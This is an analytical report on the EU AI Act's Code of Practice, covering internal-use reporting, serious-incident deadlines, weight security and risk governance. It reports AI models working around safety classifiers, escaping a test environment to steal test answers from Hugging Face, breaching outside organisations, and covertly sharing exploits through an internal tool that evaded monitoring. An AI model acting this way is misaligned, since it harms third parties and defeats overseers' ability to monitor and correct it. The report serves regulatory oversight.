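Almost everything the AI Office receives depends on a company releasing its model. If the company never does, it never reaches the deadlines for the full risk assessment and the Model Report.

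The AI Act mostly supports Papadatos. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a company places the models on the market. They should not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A company might have trouble relying on this exception if its commercial products depended on an internal model's work.

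How much the Code covers therefore depends on what happens to the model:

| Situation | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
| The company uses a model internally, then releases it | A Model Report at release, including how the company has used the model |
| The company uses an unreleased model to develop one it sells | Some information in the released model's report, which must cover planned use of other AI models in its further development |
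| The company never releases the model or uses it for a product | No Model Report |

In the first situation, the report may arrive after much of the risk has passed. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks. The most serious problems appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, but ten million responses could still include hundreds of them. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after broad internal use had begun.

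Internal use is also becoming more consequential. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether a model used only inside OpenAI had reached it earlier. If one had, internal use alone would not have required a Model Report.

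Papadatos is right about the gap in reporting, but he goes too far when he suggests that the Code ignores internal use altogether. A signatory that follows Measure 4.2 literally would assess a powerful model before using it widely on its own systems. A revised Code could require a short report when broad internal use begins, as well as the full report at release, so that the AI Office can check that this assessment was done.

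## Tracking and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track serious incidents involving their models, document them, and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The resources they put into this work must match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

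- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Measure 9.3 of the Code covers everything on the Act's list and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, in which an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. The addition matters because many breaches don't injure anyone or destroy anything. For example, the Act's list may not cover a case in which an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and reads its internal messages.

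The Code's glossary complicates this because it gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing reading. A signatory could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes a harm on the Act's list. But the other deadlines in Measure 9.3 already cover every harm on that list, so this reading would leave the deadline for breaches with little purpose. Signatories should therefore report a serious breach even if it causes none of those harms. A company that hasn't signed has a better argument for not reporting such a breach, since only the Act binds it.

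People often discuss serious incidents together with three other things:

- **Near miss:** a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, an agent finds the password to a hospital's network, and an engineer stops it before it logs in. A near miss needs no report of its own. The company must mention it when reporting a later incident if the two seem connected, and may have to update its Model Report.
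- **Misuse report:** a document in which a company describes how people have abused its models. Some of the events in it may be serious incidents, but an attempt that the company blocked usually isn't.
- **Security bug:** a weakness in software. It becomes part of a serious incident only if it contributes to one of the results above and a model was involved.

Even a successful attack on an AI company may fall outside Measure 9.3. *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (Sharma) describes an attacker who published 84 malicious versions of software packages from TanStack, an open-source library. The attacker reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Unless the attacker also used an OpenAI model or reached its weights, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under Commitment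 9.

### The deadlines

The time allowed for a first report depends on what happened:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

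Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company only needs to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. A company can miss one only in exceptional circumstances.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis, which can come later, describes the outputs that led to the incident and explains why the model produced them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

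The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all the required information within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

In an invented case, a company learns on 3 March that an attacker used its model to break into a bank's network:

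| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The company learns of its model's involvement |
| 8 March | First report due |
| 5 April | First update due |
| 20 April | The company resolves the incident |
| 19 June | Final report due |

If the company sent its first report early, on 5 March, the update would be due on 2 April, because the four weeks run from the first report. If it kept to the original dates but took until June to fix the problem, it would also have to send updates on 3 May and 31 May.

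The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a company could delay the final report by keeping the incident open. It would gain little, because each update must include whatever the company has learned about the causes.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows Commitment 9 closely. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, suggests that the form should have a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

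### What developers did before the Code

Developers were already publishing misuse reports. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, and OpenAI later published such reports regularly. In April 2025, Anthropic described an operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients.

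Some of this work tracked harm outside the company's own products. In May 2024, OpenAI rated the impact of five covert influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave none of them more than a 2. But the companies chose which cases to investigate and when to publish them. Misuse reports also start from abusers the company has caught, so they are a poor way to find harm to ordinary users.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, helped OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent incidents but did not inform regulators about any. OpenAI's programme, launched in April 2023, paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects.

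The developer frameworks contained some plans for emergencies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for internal procedures to handle events such as a security incident involving model weights or a severe jailbreak. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information with governments if a model reached a Critical Capability Level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

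These were promises to report what a model could do. They didn't require the company to report harm a model had already caused, and they gave no deadline in days. xAI came closer in August 2025, just after the Code appeared, when it listed contacting law enforcement among the steps it might take if it learned of an imminent threat, though it set no deadline either.

The companies did have one relevant legal deadline under EU data protection law, which gives an organisation 72 hours to notify a regulator of most personal data breaches, such as a leak of users' conversations. Their own frameworks imposed no comparable duty if a model helped someone attack a power station.

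In AI Frontiers, Papadatos rightly lists incident reporting among the Code's advances. But he overstates its speed when he writes that it would give regulators "real-time visibility", because the AI Office might not hear about a death until ten days after the company connected it to a model.

### What has changed since

A company that signs the safety chapter accepts these deadlines, whether or not it repeats them in its own framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents, but it is also meant to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. That law requires frontier model developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

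California also requires developers to report some events that the Code treats as near misses. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Code requires a report of the same behaviour only if it led to one of the results listed in Measure 9.3.

There is some evidence that companies now tell the regulator about incidents early. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act. That would be a clear change from the earlier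 frameworks, although an early briefing may not contain everything Measure 9.2 requires.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. They also breached four other platforms, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

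By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

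The table applies the Code and the Act to these events. The 19 cases may overlap with the others.

| Event | Reportable under the Code? | Reportable under the Act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Yes, within five days | Disputed; the case is stronger if one of the models was already on sale |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | Yes, within five days, if serious | Disputed, because they happened in testing |
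| OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal | Yes, within five days, if serious | Doubtful, because the direct effects were minor |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Those that led to a result in Measure 9.3 | Those that led to a harm on the Act's list |

The main dispute is about testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty, since the evaluation was internal and the model unreleased. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers made a similar point about both companies' incidents in October.

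But DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a product available in Europe. The exemption covers work done before a model's release, so it shouldn't protect a test of a model that is already on sale. However, the German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, the same month as the breach. If the test began before the launch, OpenAI could still try to rely on the exemption.

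*Recital 115* of the EU AI Act also gives some support for a broader duty, since it says a company should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But recitals are not legally binding, and "development" here could mean further work on a model that is already on the market. The Code is clearer, because its reporting duty covers the entire model lifecycle, which explicitly includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they can't consistently claim to follow it while treating incidents in pre-release tests as exempt.

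Even if the research exemption didn't apply, the breach might not be a serious incident under the Act's definition if it caused no injury, violation of rights or serious damage to property. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the attackers took no customer data.

For the Medicare breach, the Code's deadline would depend on when OpenAI found out. If it knew by the end of June, its first report was due by 5 July. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, and Commitment 9 does not require the AI Office to tell Australia. Nor does the Code require a company to notify an organisation attacked by its model. The Australian government might therefore not have been told until September even if OpenAI had fully complied with the Code.

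The total alone isn't enough to classify most of the 19 cases. An agent that ignored an instruction inside OpenAI's own test environment would usually be a near miss at most, while one that entered a third party's system might have caused a serious breach. The delay before publication doesn't show that OpenAI reported late, because a company can report to the AI Office without telling the public.

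### What the AI Office could have learned earlier

The deadlines help only if a company notices that something is wrong. Drawing on an August 2026 talk by two OpenAI employees, Küsters describes how copies of the model used an internal tool for distributing software as a shared message board. When one copy found a way around the restrictions, others could read and reuse it. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, and the company found out only because the extra traffic contributed to an outage.

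OpenAI then cleared the board and fixed the weaknesses that had made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the sharing of exploits eventually led to the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's findings before that breach were probably a near miss under the Code, so Commitment 9 would not have required a report at the time.

This is a weakness in the Code. If companies had to report every near miss, the AI Office would receive thousands of trivial cases. A narrower rule could require a short report whenever a model gets out of a test environment or repeatedly gets around its restrictions, even if nobody outside is harmed. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-market tests, and he notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

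The Commission has been asking for some of this information case by case. In August, it sent general requests to more than 30 AI companies. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

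The question about the number of incidents suggests that the AI Office did not have a complete count. That doesn't prove that either company broke the reporting rules, since the missing events could be near misses or cases the companies considered exempt.

The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to show that the companies reported an incident late, but it would still have to address the research exemption.

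### Tracing a harm back to a model

A hacked server leaves records of the attack, but for many other harms a developer can reasonably object that it cannot know whether its model was the cause. It may see a conversation but not what the user did afterwards. If another company built the product, the developer may not see the conversation either. Some users will also come to harm by coincidence. If a model had 100 million users and 0.8% of them died each year, as in an ordinary population, about 800,000 would die annually, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

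The Code partly addresses this problem by accepting a reasonably likely suspicion, rather than proof, that the model led to the harm. A company might have such a suspicion if its model recommended a dangerous dose of a drug and the user died after taking it, but not merely because someone who died had used the model. The company reports what it knows and states what information is missing.

The Code also requires companies to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, because that information may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Suppose a company deletes conversations after 30 days, and a hospital traces a poisoning to advice that the model gave three months earlier. The company can no longer check what the model said. If it had saved conversations that its filters flagged as medically dangerous, it might still have the evidence.

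Companies must keep the information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years. They do not have to keep every conversation, which would create serious privacy problems. Each company must therefore decide in advance which warning signs justify keeping a record, and it will sometimes choose wrongly.

Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear blame. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same position. Act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable because the Code doesn't promise immunity. If a company's root cause analysis shows that it released a model with a safeguard it knew was broken, the Commission could presumably use that finding in a case about the safeguard.

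Staying silent about an incident is also risky, because the victim may discover it independently. A company can't avoid the deadlines by not looking for incidents, because Measure 9.1 requires it to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users, other companies and third parties to report problems.

Reports from victims are especially useful when the evidence is split between organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could see that an agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. It couldn't tell which model was behind them, but OpenAI was in a position to identify it.

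## Protecting model weights from theft

Most of the safeguards discussed so far work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't filter requests, watch for misuse or switch the model off. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for stronger security, noting that someone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards.

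Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief with $1,000 could generate about 150 million words.

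Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. They can take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few employees need to handle the full file. Training methods are harder to protect because someone can pass them on in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out.

Commitment 6 of the safety chapter requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. This protection must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable under the company's own criteria. The commitment exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can already download, and it ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the weights.

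### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to define a Security Goal that states which attackers its security is meant to withstand. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

The AI Office text defines a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target company.

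The definition of insider threats is unusually wide. It covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired and AI models. An engineer who leaks the weights by accident counts as an insider, and so does a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. Including models seems sensible after the Hugging Face breach, although the breach was an attack on another organisation and not a theft of weights.

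### The measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has 25 objectives in five groups and pairs each objective with one or more measures. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Objectives | Example of an objective | Measure listed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Multi-factor authentication |
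| Unreleased weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold one |
| Interfaces to weights in use | 4 | Make the weights harder to extract | Limits on the rate of output |
| Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes that isolate the model |
| Assurance | 7 | Find weaknesses in network and physical access | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers |

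A limit on the rate of output slows a theft, which gives the security team more time to notice it. An attacker who could copy data at 100 megabytes a second would steal a two-terabyte model in less than six hours, but at 100 kilobytes a second it would take about 231 days.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix lists 802.1x authentication, a standard method of checking devices before they join a network. A company whose employees all work remotely might instead check each device whenever it connects to a company service. It would have to justify the substitution in its Model Report.

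Someone who used Appendix 4 as a checklist could therefore report a gap where there is none. They could also miss a real gap, because a company could adopt every listed measure and still fail to meet its Security Goal. The appendix has no objective specifically for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or equipment that the company gets from others. RAND estimated that a well-organised criminal group would have a 60 to 80% chance of successfully attacking a technology company with only basic security through malicious code in software the company uses.

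The attack on TanStack's software packages reached OpenAI this way. Some of the listed measures, such as tools that detect suspicious activity on devices, would help against such an attack. But a company that expected attackers to use this route would probably also need to check its suppliers' software.

### The Code's attacker on RAND's scale

RAND describes five classes of attacker and defines a security level for each. A system reaches Security Level 3 (SL3), for instance, if it can probably stop attackers of the third class.

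| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access |
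| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million and state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion and state support |

The Code's non-state attacker is almost identical to RAND's third class of attacker. Both descriptions include ten professionals and existing infrastructure, though the Code uses euros where RAND uses dollars. RAND puts insiders in the same class. The Code's minimum Security Goal therefore roughly matches SL3, although the Code never mentions that level. The Code also defines insiders more broadly than RAND, whose examples are all people.

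This doesn't mean a signatory must adopt the measures RAND suggests for SL3. Some, such as requiring more than one person to authorise sensitive access to the weights, go beyond Appendix 4. RAND says its lists are not a standard and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. The Code similarly cites RAND's report as an example of guidance with which a company can compare its security in the Model Report.

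Even a system that meets SL3 may not be secure enough. If it stopped 90% of operations by attackers of the third class, and five such groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 41%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do, so the company still has to judge the risk under Commitment 4.

### What developers promise

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table on risk treatment compares these requirements with developers' frameworks, but its paraphrase of the Code leaves out important details. For Measure 6.1, it includes the duty to name the attackers but omits the ones that every signatory must include. For Measure 6.2, it lists the five groups of measures in Appendix 4 but doesn't mention that companies may use alternatives. A reader could wrongly conclude that companies may choose which attackers to include but must use the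 listed measures.

The table also puts safety and security in the same row. As a result, the cells for Meta and xAI describe only safeguards such as filters and safety training, which do little to prevent theft. The two companies' frameworks may still cover weight security. METR found passages on the subject in 11 of the 12 policies it compared, so at least one of these two companies' policies must have covered it.

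The table below uses newer documents for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other three rows are based on the institute's summaries of 2025 documents. "Not in summary" means only that the institute did not mention the item.

| | Attackers named | Security level named | Outside audit | When the commitment starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's minimum | Non-state groups, insiders (including models) and others the company expects | None | If the company's own expertise is inadequate | During development, with measures added as capabilities grow |
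| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Individuals and small teams, in its industry-wide recommendations | Its own ASL-3; RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Outside review of some risk reports | Tied to capability thresholds; ASL-3 already applies |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Its own Level 2+, based on RAND's SL2, for misuse risks | Penetration testing, but not necessarily by outsiders | Specific levels at capability thresholds; general security earlier |
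| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Not in summary for theft of weights | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary for security |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary for security |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary for security |

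The OpenAI row is the least reliable guide to current practice because the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework is more likely to contain a Security Goal than the older Preparedness Framework. According to the institute, the Preparedness Framework gave only illustrative examples of security controls. Such examples commit a company to less than naming the attackers it will stop.

#### Anthropic and insiders

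Anthropic's policy differs most clearly from the Code. ASL-3 is the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. In May 2025, two months before the AI Office published the Code, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026).

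The institute assessed the version of the policy that made this change. In its table, it credits ASL-3 with clearly defining which attackers are in and out of scope, but doesn't mention that some insiders are out of scope. The entry therefore makes ASL-3 look like a good match for Measure 6.1, although the excluded attackers are the main reason to doubt the match.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. The comparison is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but a single employee could also post the weights online, where anyone could download them and Anthropic could not get them back.

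The Code's definition of insiders does not exclude people who are highly skilled or linked to a state. Measure 6.2 allows a company to introduce its security measures in stages, but Measure 6.1 contains no such allowance for the Security Goal. A Security Goal that copied the 2025 scope of ASL-3 would therefore be too narrow for the Code.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but doesn't restate which attackers they cover. It may have set a wider goal in its Frontier Compliance Framework or in the confidential copy for the AI Office. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. That plan fits the Code's wide definition of insider threats well, although Anthropic ties it to the threshold for automated research.

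#### Google DeepMind's new level

Google DeepMind has moved closer to the Code. Version 3.0 of its framework referred to security levels generally aligned with RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4. For misuse risks, version 3.1 introduced a Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These are the two kinds of attacker that the Code requires every signatory to include. SL2 itself doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

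Level 2+ may still fall short of SL3, because adding measures against these attackers does not necessarily mean being able to stop them. Google DeepMind also allows itself to accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching the security other companies apply to similar models.

Such a comparison wouldn't be enough under the Code. If every leading developer were vulnerable to the ten-person team, all of them would fail to meet the minimum Security Goal. A signatory can use competitors' practices as evidence of what works, but it must show that its own measures meet the goal.

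#### Audits and thresholds

The Code calls for independent external security reviews only if a company lacks the expertise to do the checks itself, so a framework that omits them doesn't necessarily fall short of the Code. It also expects other tests, such as red-teaming and checks on staff integrity. The requirement for external reviews is weaker than the one for model evaluations, where a company normally needs outside testers even if its own are excellent.

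According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's 2025 security standard required audits. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included having outside teams simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers. Its current policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Those reviewers would consider security as part of the overall risk but would not necessarily test it.

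More importantly, developers typically tie their security promises to capability thresholds, whereas Commitment 6 applies to every model with systemic risk unless the exemption covers it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had not reached any of the critical levels the institute listed for biological, cyber or automated-research risks. Under the Code, a similar new model would still need a Security Goal that included the ten-person team and insiders.

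Google DeepMind says it also applies security measures before a model reaches a threshold, which reduces the practical difference. But its framework specifies a security level only for models that have reached a threshold. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the framework which attackers the company expects to stop.

### State attackers

The Code doesn't explicitly require protection against state attackers. The external attacker it defines precisely is a non-state group, and a company could write a valid Security Goal without naming any government if it had good reason not to expect an attack from one.

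As models improve, companies will find it harder to justify leaving states out of their security goals. The Code requires the goal to cover "other expected threat actors", which can include states, and companies must consider their models' expected capabilities as well as their current ones. If a model could replace the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, its developer would struggle to explain why no state would want it. The company must also keep the risk from theft acceptable, so it would still have to address a likely thief that its goal left out.

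RAND estimated that states are much harder to stop than non-state groups. It gave a non-state group at most a 20% chance of getting its own candidate hired at the target company, compared with 40 to 60% for a standard operation by a leading state and over 80% for a top-priority one. RAND also estimated that the most capable countries could each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. The experts it consulted disagreed much more about states than about weaker attackers, partly because many state operations never become public.

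None of the five developers clearly promises to withstand such attacks. Anthropic comes closest to saying when a developer should withstand them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but this is only a recommendation. Its own plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these projects by April 2026, but they do not commit it to achieving that level of security.

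Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework included a security level aligned with SL4, but the company treats its levels as recommendations and can accept other security measures it considers adequate. The institute's summaries record no promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI to protect weights from theft by states.

This caution is reasonable. Companies need to keep commercial models online, which makes them hard to isolate, and RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. RAND defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. If the Code required every signatory to reach that level now, companies would probably either fail or make claims that nobody could verify.

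A company can still be open about which attackers it can't yet stop. Publishing a list of its security controls might help a thief, but saying that its security is designed to stop criminal groups but not leading states would reveal much less. It would also give the AI Office a specific claim to question when the company's next model becomes more valuable to steal.

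## Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 requires signatories to decide who inside the company is responsible for the duties described so far, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk. It is easy to misjudge company documents against this commitment, because the Code's most detailed passages on the subject describe only one possible way to comply.

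### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the AI Office text names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping with the risk work and keeping watch over it.
- **Assurance:** giving the board, or another suitable independent body, evidence that the company's risk work is adequate.

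To illustrate how they differ, suppose a company's head of product wants to launch a coding model. She owns the risk, so she must have the model tested, add safeguards and withhold it if the risk is unacceptable. Her team reports that the model scored 57% on a set of hacking challenges, just below the 60% threshold for the company's next risk tier.

The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for launching products, supports and monitors this work. He notices that the team left out the five-point safety margin. Including it puts the model in the higher tier, so he tells the head of product that the model needs stronger safeguards.

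The head of internal audit provides assurance. She reviews the last ten releases rather than repeating the tests, finds that three also lacked a margin, and reports this to the board's risk committee, which is responsible for oversight. The committee orders management to make the margin a compulsory step. The audit is partly a criticism of the chief risk officer, who missed the earlier errors. Because he takes part in the assessments, someone else has to judge whether his checks are good enough.

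The Code does not specify who makes the final decision to release a model. Oversight covers the company's processes, so a board could review those processes regularly without ever voting on a model. A signatory must, however, explain in the Model Report how it reached its decision. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' frameworks also leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

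### What the Code requires and what it presumes

Measure 8.1 requires a company to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them across its levels, from the board to the operational teams, in a way that suits its structure. Those levels include internal and external auditors only "if available".

Under the Code, a company is presumed to fulfil the Measure if it meets all four conditions. The conditions are easier for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger.

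| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | Easier condition for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may have the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities that may create the risk, such as research, with managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities | At least one executive with this task |
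| Assurance | A head of audit or similar, with an internal audit function or its equivalent, and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the risk work |

A company without a board committee, an independent risk executive or an internal audit department can still comply with the Measure, but it loses the presumption and has to show that its own arrangement is clear and suitable. For example, a large developer whose chief scientist both runs research and monitors the risks from it fails the condition on support and monitoring, but it could point to a deputy who does the monitoring and reports directly to the board.

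The presumption also applies only to Measure 8.1, not to the rest of Commitment 8 or to the AI Act. The conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so a committee that meets once a year may not be enough for a company that releases a powerful model every month.

In October 2026 the EU Publications Office published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. DG CNECT is the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification. It draws on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries to offer priorities for implementing each of the three Measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It summarises Measure 8.1 as requiring companies to define and allocate the four responsibilities,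 and this summary mentions no compulsory committee, risk executive or audit department.

DG CNECT interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose, as is standard in EU law. The wording and context of Measure 8.1 both suggest that the four conditions are optional. "Presumed to be fulfilled, if" describes one sufficient way to comply, and "if available" would make little sense if every company had to have internal auditors.

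The Measure's purpose limits this freedom. A developer that gave all four responsibilities to its head of product would have defined them clearly, but nobody would be checking her work. The report also considers two legal principles. *Effet utile*, the principle that a legal provision should have a practical effect, counts against such an arrangement, while proportionality favours simpler arrangements for smaller companies.

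### What the companies' documents contain

The Future of Life Institute governance table from November 2025 presents conditional requirements as unconditional. In its left column, signatories "will designate an assurance role" and "will assign a specific committee" to oversight. A reader who relied on the table would wrongly count a missing committee as a gap.

The institute's table includes a risk executive who supports and monitors the risk work, but its wording is too lenient. It omits the condition that this person must not run research or product development, so the head of product could take the job.

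The institute's findings are more useful when sorted by the Code's four responsibilities:

| Framework | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on release | Responsible Scaling Officer | Security audits; outside review of procedures about once a year |
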